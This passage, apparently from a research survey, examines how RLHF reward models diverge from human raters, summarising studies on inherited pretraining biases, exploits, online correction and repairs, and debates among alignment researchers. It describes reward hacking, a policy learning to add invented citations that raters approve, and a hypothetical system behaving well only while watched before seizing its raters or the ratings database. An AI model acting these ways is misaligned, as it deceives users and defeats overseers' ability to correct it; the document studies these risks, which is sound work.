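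### Leanings from the pretrained model

When many functions fit the ratings, something other than the ratings determines which one the network learns. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that one factor is the language model that the reward model starts from. They studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

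To avoid guessing which answers a reward model would score highly, they gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. They used 54 such questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then checked how the reward models had ranked 263 words from a psychological word list. The list sorts terms into "agency", meaning individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and "communion", meaning relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

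Reward models built on Llama ranked the agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect something like values. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, and researchers usually call a value around 0.5 medium. With bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.4 means that a value drawn at random from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

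The average difference is modest, but training pushes a policy toward the top of the ranking, where the difference is larger. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based reward models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based ones had 3.67 and 2.33.

The ten reward models came from different developers who used different data, so this comparison alone can't isolate the cause. Christian and colleagues followed the difference back through the training process. The ordinary language models underneath, Llama and Gemma, already gave higher probability to agency and communion words respectively, both before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. To compare the two families directly, the researchers used a fact about training with a KL penalty. In theory, such training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer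 by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Running this backward gives an implied reward for any pair of models:

implied reward of x = c · log(p_new(x) / p_old(x)) + a constant

Here c is a positive number that depends on the strength of the penalty. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The researchers weighted this reward by how probable the token was under the two models, because tokens that neither would ever produce could otherwise dominate. For the "greatest thing ever" question, the top token was "Freedom", and "Love" came second from the bottom, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, with Llama models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

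In a final, controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings, and found the same pattern. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another dataset, the two came close together only with roughly 100,000.

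Differences between other pairs lasted longer. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based ones after training on 100,000 preferences. Two reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also showed a large gap. But their training method is designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings, so that result is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models.

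The study compared reward models only with one another, not with people, but we can still learn something about e from it. If two reward models learned from the same ratings, the raters can't be the source of a difference between them. Suppose the two models' scores for an answer differ by d, after removing any constant difference for the prompt. Then at least one model is wrong about the raters' score by d/2 or more, because that score can't be closer than d/2 to both.

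It is unclear how far the finding extends. One-word answers are unusual, and few raters ever compare "Love" with "Freedom", so little in the raters' data counteracts the pretrained model's leanings. The controlled runs used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters and a method that adjusts a small part of the network, which may leave more of the original model in place than full retraining would. On the other hand, the researchers closely measured only two dimensions of value, and aligning many dimensions with the raters at once could take more data.

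### Why equal robustness does not mean equal mistakes

A robustness test might bound these added errors, if a network that resists attacks about as well as people do also makes about the same mistakes. Vision experiments by Gaziv and colleagues made this seem plausible, because pictures designed to fool adversarially trained networks also fooled people.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the idea with four image classifiers that are among the most robust to small changes. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. They kept three pictures for each combination of the six classifier pairs and 56 ordered pairs of classes, 1,008 in all. Sixty people then chose between the two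 classes with no time limit, with ten people judging each picture.

The participants mostly agreed with one another. On pictures made to target a given classifier, the majority vote of nine participants predicted the tenth's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' predictions matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would (50%). Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the classifiers stayed near chance.

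The two classifiers targeted by each picture gave opposite answers, so a participant choosing between those answers had to agree with exactly one of them. The four classifiers' rates of agreement with participants therefore had to average about 50%, but each classifier's own rate could have been higher or lower. If one classifier had drawn its boundaries where people do, participants would usually have agreed with it. Reznik and colleagues simulated that case, and the humanlike classifier matched the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, far more often than any real classifier matched the real participants.

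A fairer measure of the general gap comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, and the more robust ones did not agree with people more often.

A robustness score could not have revealed this, partly because it measures how many pictures are misjudged, not which ones. If a classifier and a person each misjudge 26 pictures in 100, their scores are identical whether they share all 26 mistakes or none. The score also covers only a narrow set of inputs. These classifiers had learned to keep their answer when every pixel value changed by no more than 4/255, so their training did not specify where the boundary between a lion and a race car should run in pictures far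 from any photograph. People still have firm opinions about such pictures. A reward model faces the same situation when a policy writes answers unlike any that raters compared.

Classifiers can also be confident about images in which people see nothing recognizable. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered small pictures until they looked like colored noise, choosing changes that preserved the attacked network's original label. That network was still 100% accurate when a second, independent network had fallen to about 49%. Adversarial training did not prevent this. Evidence from only five volunteers suggests that people also struggle to recognize the altered pictures. In language, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that leading reward models can score text that people recognize as gibberish above good answers.

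### People and model judges on the same answers

A few studies have shown the same flawed text to people and to models. The models include reward models and "model judges", which are general-purpose language models instructed to grade answers. A model judge has not necessarily learned from any particular group of raters, so its mistakes are weaker evidence about what a model copies from its raters. But reward models start out as language models of the same kind, so a model judge's biases are a reasonable guide to what a reward model may inherit.

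Length is the best-documented difference between reward models and their raters. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then had other raters and the reward models compare each edited version with the original. Overall, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as people did (84.1%). When the edit shortened the summary, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. A separate breakdown in the paper, with slightly different figures, shows the two nearly level on edits that lengthened the summary, at 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people.

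*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Model judges and people rated how wordy the same samples of text were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the text's length, compared with 0.44 for people. Squaring these correlations shows that length accounts for about 76% of the variation in the judges' ratings and 19% in people's. This suggests that the judges rate wordiness mostly by length, while people take other things into account. It doesn't show that the judges reward padding, because they were rating wordiness and not quality.

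The evidence on flattery is more mixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people with four reward models on pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated a superficial trait such as length, vagueness or agreeableness. The reward models' choices differed from people's by varying amounts, with the smallest gap, about 15%, for heavily structured answers. The reward models favored agreeable answers about as often as people did. Language models used as judges chose the more sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. One possible explanation is that training on ratings brings a language model's preferences closer to people's on the traits the ratings cover.

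According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that model judges mark answers down for expressing uncertainty and that people don't. A policy trained on such scores could learn to stop admitting doubt even though no rater had penalized such admissions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work showing that models grading essays penalize minor errors that people overlook. This stricter grading could be an improvement if the minor errors matter.

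Reward models and human raters share some weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. A reward model that matched people perfectly would still be easy to exploit in these ways.

Reward models with different random seeds disagree, and averaging them removes some errors. But Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people.

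### Training once on a fixed set of ratings

A reward model trained on one batch of ratings can match its raters well for a while. In the summarization project, the larger reward model agreed with a rater on 62.3% of comparisons between summaries from the policy trained to maximize that model's reward. Two raters agreed with each other on 60.4%, with a wide margin of error. By that measure, the reward model was as good as another rater, even on outputs from that policy.

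Under much harder optimization, a similar reward model became worse than useless. The raters' judgment was also close to what the developers wanted, since raters agreed with the researchers (77%) at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Most of the lost quality must therefore have come from e. A policy trained directly on the raters' scores would not have learned to write summaries that raters disliked. Nobody ran that experiment, and such a policy might have found other ways to get high scores from them, but these would have had to reduce quality a great deal to match the loss. Under optimization this strong, the reward model was almost certainly more exploitable than its raters.

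The turning point depends on the ratings, the network and how far the policy moves, and there is no general rule for locating it. A test on held-out comparisons can't locate it either, because those comparisons were collected before the policy moved. Developers can stop early or keep the policy close to its starting point, but they need people to check the policy's current outputs to know whether they stopped early enough.

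Looking at outputs works best for finding crude failures, such as a summary that ends in "pls halp". An inherited preference for freedom over love is much harder to notice, because each answer it favors may look reasonable to the person rating it. To find such a preference, developers would have to compare many outputs at once, or train a second reward model from a different starting point on the same ratings and see where the two disagree.

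## Correcting the reward model with new ratings during training

The people who check a policy's current outputs can also help correct the reward model. In online feedback, raters keep judging the policy's latest outputs during training, and developers keep refitting the reward model to the growing set of ratings. Raters therefore soon see exploits that fool only the reward model. If this works quickly enough, e, the reward model's departure from its raters, may not matter much in practice.

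### How the loop works

One round goes as follows:

1. Training raises the policy's average score, and the policy starts to write answers that the reward model overrates, such as padded ones.
2. Raters compare a sample of the new answers and mark the padded ones down.
3. Developers add these comparisons to the old ones and refit the reward model, which now gives padded answers a low score.
4. Training resumes. Padding no longer pays, so the policy moves on, either to better answers or to another exploit.

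The new ratings help because they cover answers that the old ones didn't. In the earlier padding example, comparisons among ordinary answers couldn't show whether the reward model had learned to reward thoroughness, length or the average of the two. A single comparison between a thorough answer and a padded one can show this, because raters prefer the thorough answer and only the thoroughness rule predicts that choice.

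Liu and colleagues compare the underlying problem to adaptive data analysis, in which researchers choose each test after seeing earlier results, so their original data stop being a fair check. In this comparison, new ratings correspond to fresh data.

With online feedback, the reward model also needs to be accurate on fewer outputs at a time. The bound of 2h + 2e on lost quality counts errors only on outputs that the search can reach. The search lasts only until the next refit, whereas with a single batch of ratings it lasts for all of training, so e has to be small only for outputs near the policy's current behavior. Frequent refitting keeps each search short, and as the earlier best-of-N example showed, a short search is much less likely to find a rare overrated answer.

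The final reward model may still misjudge many outputs unlike those the policy produces. These errors are harmless if developers discard the reward model after training, because users only interact with the policy. But developers often keep it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, point out that people reuse reward models to rank answers and to steer other models as they generate text. In those uses, the reward model has to score outputs that no correction round covered.

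### Whether weak robustness only costs more ratings

FAR AI acknowledged in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that online feedback helps, but warned that a policy might exploit its reward model faster than people could supply corrections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected in a 2023 discussion of the essay, and FAR AI co-founder Adam Gleave replied.

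Greenblatt held that RLHF with online feedback needs raters who are hard for the AI system to fool, but doesn't need a reward model that is hard to fool. A reward model with many blind spots just needs more ratings to reach the same result, so poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency. Greenblatt believed that sample efficiency improves as models grow, and expected commercial incentives to improve it further. The reward model only has to capture people's preferences about what the policy does now, not be right about every input. Each batch of ratings then lets developers optimize a little further. Greenblatt thought the same reasoning applied to debate and similar schemes, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

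Gleave accepted that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but questioned how many ratings this would take. The number might grow linearly if the reward model generalizes correctly from each correction, but exponentially if raters have to correct most exploits one by one. In the exponential case, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human ratings. Gleave also noted that adversarial training has made models harder to fool but left them vulnerable at any practical amount of computing. The RLHF loop does much the same thing by accident, and Gleave saw no reason for it to work better.

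Greenblatt replied that if ratings were so inefficient, the effects should already be visible. RLHF was commercially popular, and developers had not abandoned it for cheaper and less safe training signals. Gleave objected that RLHF had made each generation of models better behaved, so the same extrapolation would imply that nobody needs to worry about AI safety. Greenblatt answered that a trend is good evidence unless there is a specific reason to expect it to break. There is an obvious reason in the case of AI takeover risk, and Greenblatt asked what the reason was for ratings.

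Gleave answered that developers will want systems that far outperform people. So far, RLHF has mostly brought out abilities that the pretrained network already had, which takes few ratings. Teaching a new ability takes many more training steps, and Gleave doubted that people could rate outputs fast enough to keep up, especially since developers find it a nuisance to collect ratings during training and do as little of it as they can. Greenblatt thought that bringing out what the network already knows might be enough for superhuman performance, because a network that predicts human writing very well probably has to be smarter than the writers.

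Since then, developers have taught models many new abilities on program-checked tasks, which need no reward model. Gleave's scenario still applies to other tasks.

### Counting the corrections

A toy example shows how much depends on generalization. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 kinds of exploit, and each round of training exposes 10 of them, which raters then mark down. Each correction might fix only the exploit it concerns, or each round's corrections might also fix half of the exploits that nobody has seen yet.

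| Rounds completed | Kinds left if corrections fix only themselves | Kinds left if they also fix half of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 990 | 495 |
| 3 | 970 | 116 |
| 5 | 950 | 22 |
| 7 | 930 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Raters have to see all 1,000 kinds without generalization, but only 66 with it. The gap widens as the number of kinds grows. With 10,000 kinds, the rule without generalization needs 1,000 rounds and the rule with it needs 10.

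Gleave's exponential case arises when exploits combine. Suppose an answer can have any combination of 20 superficial features that the reward model wrongly rewards, and each combination needs its own correction. There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million, so correcting them all at 10 per round would take more than 100,000 rounds. If correcting one feature fixes it in every combination, 20 corrections, or two rounds, are enough.

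Refitting the reward model can also open new kinds of exploit. If it opens five for every ten it closes, progress takes about twice as long. If it opens ten, the number of kinds doesn't fall, and raters could work forever while the policy moves from one exploit to the next.

On Greenblatt's view, though, raters never need to correct every kind of exploit. If the policy can reach only 30 of the 1,000 kinds, three rounds are enough even if corrections don't generalize at all. The dispute therefore depends on how well corrections generalize and how many exploits the policy can reach, and the toy case can't settle either question.

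Go-playing programs provide one test of generalization. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* (Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary that beat a superhuman version of the program KataGo in 94 games out of 100, after training with 8% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. KataGo misjudged large circular groups of stones, and amateur players could learn to exploit this flaw. The researchers and KataGo's lead developer tried to fix it, without success at that time. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses that worked against the known adversaries, but the researchers then found new kinds of adversary that beat the defended programs.

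This supports Gleave's doubt about generalization more than it refutes Greenblatt. A Go adversary can search indefinitely against a fixed program, whereas RLHF developers can cut the search short at any point by collecting new ratings and refitting the reward model.

### Whether a brief mistake does lasting harm

The two also disagreed about what an exploited reward model would lead to. Gleave divided failures of RLHF into three groups: raters may reward the wrong thing because the policy has fooled them, the reward model may fail to predict the raters, or training may produce a capable policy that pursues something other than reward. Gleave found all three plausible and saw no reason to rank the reward model's failure far below the others.

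Greenblatt thought that failure was harmless, because a policy that exploits only the reward model just does its job somewhat worse. Even a policy that isn't clever can do this, so the problem should appear early, when developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Greenblatt also used "reward hacking" mainly to mean fooling people, and considered a fooled reward model a case of poor sample efficiency, whereas Gleave used the term for fooling the reward model.

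The overoptimized Reddit summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment fit Greenblatt's description, since anyone who read them could see that something was wrong. Exploits that look like ordinary good answers are harder to dismiss, because people may not notice them in time to correct them.

Gleave worried most that rewarding bad behavior even briefly might have lasting effects. Gleave pictured training as a path through a space of possible programs. If the path starts at a harmless program and training rewards only good behavior, the system may plausibly stay harmless as it grows more capable. But if training rewards bad behavior at some point, it may build a component that works against people's interests. When raters later mark that behavior down, training could remove the component or make it better at getting past the raters. Gleave agreed with Greenblatt that the reward model would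 only have to be robust around the current policy to avoid this, but thought existing reward models fell short even of that. Greenblatt expected that rewarding a few exploits during training would make little difference to how the final policy behaves in new situations. Neither had an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

Gleave proposed a way to avoid rewarding bad behavior. Developers would train the policy on the current reward model, collect ratings of the result, and refit the reward model. They would then roll the policy back to its last saved version, discarding any exploit it had learned, and repeat the training with the improved reward model, moving on only when people approve of the result. Gleave expected this to need many more ratings than ordinary RLHF, and suggested that the number of extra ratings would be a good measure of how much the lack of robustness matters.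 Greenblatt asked what safety property this would provide, since sample efficiency was the only one that seemed important.

Their exchange resumed in July 2023, in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*. Greenblatt remained skeptical and invited critics to explain why needing ratings more often would be a serious problem. Gleave now mostly agreed with Greenblatt that in ordinary RLHF with repeated feedback, the problem is sample efficiency. At worst, the policy would bounce from one exploit to the next, which Gleave called "useless, but probably not that dangerous."

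Gleave still had several reservations. The number of ratings needed might still grow exponentially. Sample efficiency might already be poor, since Gleave would not have called any model of the time aligned and expected that nearly unlimited high-quality ratings would make them much more aligned. It might also vary by task, so that people mostly hear about the tasks where RLHF works. Developers would then train systems for the remaining tasks on less reliable signals. Gleave was most interested in the disagreement about outputs too complex for a person to judge, because the loop gets no correction there. The best reply Gleave could see for Greenblatt was that a model could imitate people well enough to answer "I don't know" whenever they would, leaving those cases to AI-assisted judging. Gleave thought this would still be hard, though easier than full robustness. Lasting harm had become less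 central to Gleave's concerns, and Gleave said the worry about robustness would remain even if developers restarted the policy after every update.

### Running the loop for several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of rating and training. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the raters, and its scores also defined true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the simulated ratings had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the simulated raters compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions.

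Overoptimization shrank from round to round. After one round, policies more than about 200 units of KL divergence from the starting policy received negative scores from the simulated raters, while policies from later rounds still received positive scores at similar distances. Fitting each new reward model to the ratings from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tested.

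The researchers also compared ways of starting the policy in each round. Resetting it to the original policy every time was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, an overoptimized policy often failed to recover, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new ratings to learn from. Gleave's proposal differs in resetting the policy only to the last checkpoint, but the result suggests that correcting the reward model doesn't always undo what the policy has learned. This is weak evidence for Gleave's fear of a component that works against people. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's loss of variety after long training, which leaves it with too few different answers to learn from.

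The study is closer to Greenblatt's assumptions than real training is. The simulated raters can't be wrong, because their scores define quality, so h is zero and only e remains for the loop to reduce. Their ratings are also free. Even so, four rounds made the exploits much less damaging but didn't remove them. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger reward models did better.

### What the KL penalty protects against

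Gleave thought the main reason RLHF might manage without a robust reward model was the KL penalty, and Greenblatt also counted it as part of the picture. It reduces the number of corrections needed by keeping the policy near answers that raters have already judged. The best policy under the penalty follows the exponential rule behind the earlier comparison of Llama and Gemma, where β is the strength of the penalty:

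new probability of x ∝ old probability of x · e^(R(x)/β)

Suppose β is 1, the starting policy writes a certain exploit once in a million answers, and all other answers get the same score. If the reward model overrates the exploit by 5 points, the exploit's probability relative to other answers grows by a factor of about 148, and the new policy writes it about once in 6,700 answers. At 10 points, the new policy writes it about 2% of the time, and at 14 points about 55% of the time. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the overrating, so with β at 0.5, overrating the exploit by 7 points is enough to reach 55%. The penalty therefore keeps a rare exploit rare unless the reward model greatly overrates it.

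Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that which case applies depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If they become rarer fast enough (a light tail), the best policy reaches higher and higher true quality as developers loosen the penalty. If they become rarer more slowly than exponentially (a heavy tail), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice, so future reward signals might behave differently.

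The penalty also holds back good answers. If the starting policy writes an excellent answer once in a million times, and that answer deserves 5 more points than the rest, its frequency also rises only to once in 6,700. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the KL penalty as the mainstream safeguard, but says that it can constrain improvement too much and that a looser constraint on the overall distribution of outputs leaves the policy more room. Gleave raised a related concern that if the pretrained model already has harmful tendencies, a penalty that keeps the policy close to it will help preserve them.

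### Training without an explicit reward model

Greenblatt also argued that RLHF doesn't strictly need a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), then a new method, trains the policy directly on raters' comparisons. It gives each answer an implied reward, β · log(p_new(x) / p_old(x)), of the kind that Christian and colleagues computed for pairs of language models. DPO then puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until they predict the raters' choices. Suppose β is 1 and raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. The fit is exact if, for example, training doubles A's probability and halves B's. The implied rewards then differ by log 4, or about 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to 80%.

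Greenblatt thought that anyone worried about exploitable reward models should regard DPO as a complete solution. Gleave suspected that DPO only hid the problem, because it comes from the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty and so should create similar incentives. Gleave wasn't confident of this and suggested testing it. A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that DPO and two related methods consistently overoptimized in models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), performance usually rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

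Removing the separate reward model doesn't supply judgments of answers that nobody compared, so DPO needs new ratings as well.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Collecting new human ratings is slow and expensive, so several teams have tried to find and correct a reward model's errors automatically. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Adv-RM, which first searches automatically for bad answers that a reward model scores highly. They ran the search on three leading reward models, with 27 billion, 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the reward model had chosen the worse answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs found for the three models. Each model had its own flaws, and exploits of one rarely worked on another. For example, one model scored answers highly for repeating the prompt, and another for lacking punctuation.

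To test a repair, the researchers trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models and added about 1,000 of the exploits that the search found to the training data. They paired each exploit with an ordinary answer labeled as better, without collecting new human ratings. They retrained from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the usual way.

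These results support Greenblatt's side of the dispute, since a few thousand corrections were enough to defeat an effective search. But the corrections mostly improved stability. In the simulated tests, they only slightly raised the best quality that a policy reached. Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the final policy worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. The process used about three times as much computing as standard RLHF. The search also relied on disagreement between reward models, so it would miss any bad answer that all of them overrate. Although this search failed after two rounds, a different kind might still succeed, just as a different kind of adversary got past the Go defenses.

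Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, uses the reward model itself to guide the search for its failures. They tested it on two safety datasets, one with 42,537 comparisons and the other with about 74,000. They looked for failures around the 5% of comparisons that they expected to influence the reward model most, then added the corrected examples to the data, about 4,250 of them for the first dataset. They then altered test answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or capitalizing or misspelling harmful words. On average, the repaired reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones did, except when harmful words were capitalized. A competing method expanded the data about eightfold but produced less robust reward models.

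On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness, because generating every possible failure may be infeasible.

Repairing the reward model by editing it directly takes fewer resources. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changed only the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into a score, so that the score depended less on features the researchers had linked to known exploits. They tested eight reward models on pairs of answers where one answer had a hidden flaw, such as fake legal authority or missing caveats. For the flaws the edit targeted, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the sound answer rose by 21.1 percentage points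 on average, and results on other flaws changed little. The researchers did not train a policy on the edited models, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to get around the edit.

### When a repair moves the problem

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show why that last test matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a leading reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, a common remedy for reward models that favor long answers. They trained four times at each penalty strength.

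| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the repair worked. RLHF without the penalty had left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that this happens because hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages, and because reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident. They use the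 term reward bias substitution for cases where removing one way to earn a high score pushes the policy toward other ways correlated with it.

They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect the problem. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and test answers, but different starting policies. Every score computed on the test answers is identical in all four, even one based on perfect knowledge of true quality. But after training, the repair succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the problem in a third and overcorrects in the fourth. To tell the cases apart, developers have to use the repaired reward model to train a policy or select outputs, then measure the true quality of the resulting outputs and any change in other traits, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs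 and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

Retesting two published repairs with best-of-N selection revealed failures that the original kind of test would have missed. One repair reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models tested favored shorter answers after the repair. With one of the repaired models, best-of-N accuracy on a set of math problems fell by 3.6 points.

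Online feedback provides part of what Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because raters see what the policy writes after the repair. Whether they catch the shift depends on what they check. A rater who looks up the answer to a trivia question would mark down an overconfident error, but one who judges by tone might reward it and so share the error.

No study described here has shown that a repaired reward model is as hard to fool as people. Bukharin and colleagues used human judges to confirm that exploits were bad, but their search for exploits targeted reward models. Wolf and colleagues simulated their raters. Pathmanathan and Huang, and the HARVE researchers, tested reward models on fixed sets of altered or flawed answers without measuring how people did on the same task. Lamparth and colleagues measured what a policy learned from a reward model but did not train another policy on human ratings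 for comparison. None of them ran the same search against both a reward model and live raters.

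## When only the raters' own errors remain

If the corrections succeed completely, the reward model gives every answer exactly the score its raters would give. The error e is then zero, and a search against the reward model loses at most 2h of true quality, where h is the raters' largest error. The reward model is no more exploitable than its raters in the strictest sense. The policy can exploit only the raters' mistakes, but developers are less likely to notice those than any other errors.

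### Exploits that raters approve of

When a policy writes gibberish that only the reward model scores highly, raters mark it down and the next refit removes the exploit. If an output fools the raters too, the same loop reinforces the error. Suppose a policy starts adding invented citations to its answers, and raters like citations but rarely look them up. The raters prefer the new answers, and the refitted reward model scores them higher. Training then makes answers with invented citations more common, so the policy becomes less honest even though online feedback is working as designed.

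Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer with invented citations to an otherwise identical honest answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores the answer with invented citations ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. More ratings make that estimate more precise but don't shrink it. Suppose also that the starting policy writes the two answers equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, as in one of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization runs. The policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty multiplies the odds of the invented citations by 1.5^10, or about 58, so it writes them about 98% of the time.

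Developers usually check a new policy by asking people whether they prefer it to the old one and by reading samples themselves, but these checks can miss this problem. Wen and colleagues point out that developers, among whom they count themselves and their readers, can normally spot a failing model by looking at a few examples. They add that this may not work when the outputs mislead people, because developers can be misled too.

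Whether anyone can detect an exploit depends on who is looking and for how long. A librarian could expose an invented citation in a minute, and a program that fooled every rater may crash the first time a customer runs it. Some exploits that the ratings alone won't reveal therefore come to light later, through other people or consequences.

### Yudkowsky's argument that raters' errors will be learned

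Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this worry in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 20 concerns human raters, who in Yudkowsky's words make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The argument has three steps:

1. Because raters' errors follow patterns, a model that includes the patterns predicts ratings better than one that leaves them out.
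2. A learner that predicts ratings well will therefore learn the errors along with the raters' good judgment.
3. A system that maximizes the predicted ratings will look for cases where the errors raise the score.

A larger network or more data makes the second step more likely. Yudkowsky attributes the problem to the environment, not the optimizer, because the errors are already in the ratings. He concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing the raters' rewards would kill the raters.

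In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, why errors in ratings should be fatal. Tyre suggests that a reward model with predictable errors would just lose some value in the places where it was wrong. Wentworth thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are nearly right, whereas in many situations people's ratings are very far from what they want. Wentworth's examples come from happiness research and personal experience. People greatly underestimate how much the length of their commute affects their happiness. Standing in line might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it, so someone rating the day afterward would overrate it.

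Those errors are harmful but not deadly. Wentworth's deadly cases involve a capable system that has come to pursue high ratings for their own sake. Such a system might lock its raters into suits that press the approval button, or fill the ratings database with approvals. Tyre objected that training would punish such behavior. Tyre expected that if raters kept marking down harm to people in simulated tests, the system would learn "don't hurt people", a simpler rule than a detailed model of the rating process and so likely to form earlier. Wentworth replied that a system with an accurate model of its training might behave well in a simulation only because it knew real raters were watching from outside. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would favor seizing the raters.

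Tyre then noticed that safety seemed to require the right amount of generalization. A system has to generalize from "stabbing people is bad" and "shooting people is bad" to something like "violating people's bodies is bad", or it will find a method that nobody thought to mark down. If it generalizes further, to "do whatever the rating process rewards", the protection disappears. Neither of them had evidence about how far training would make a system generalize.

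Wentworth also makes clear that item 20 describes what happens if a system optimizes hard for human ratings, and leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system. The less dramatic part of the argument applies to reward models either way. Training rewards whatever raters overrate, so a policy can learn to exploit their errors without having any goal that concerns raters.

### Predicting a person or judging as a person does

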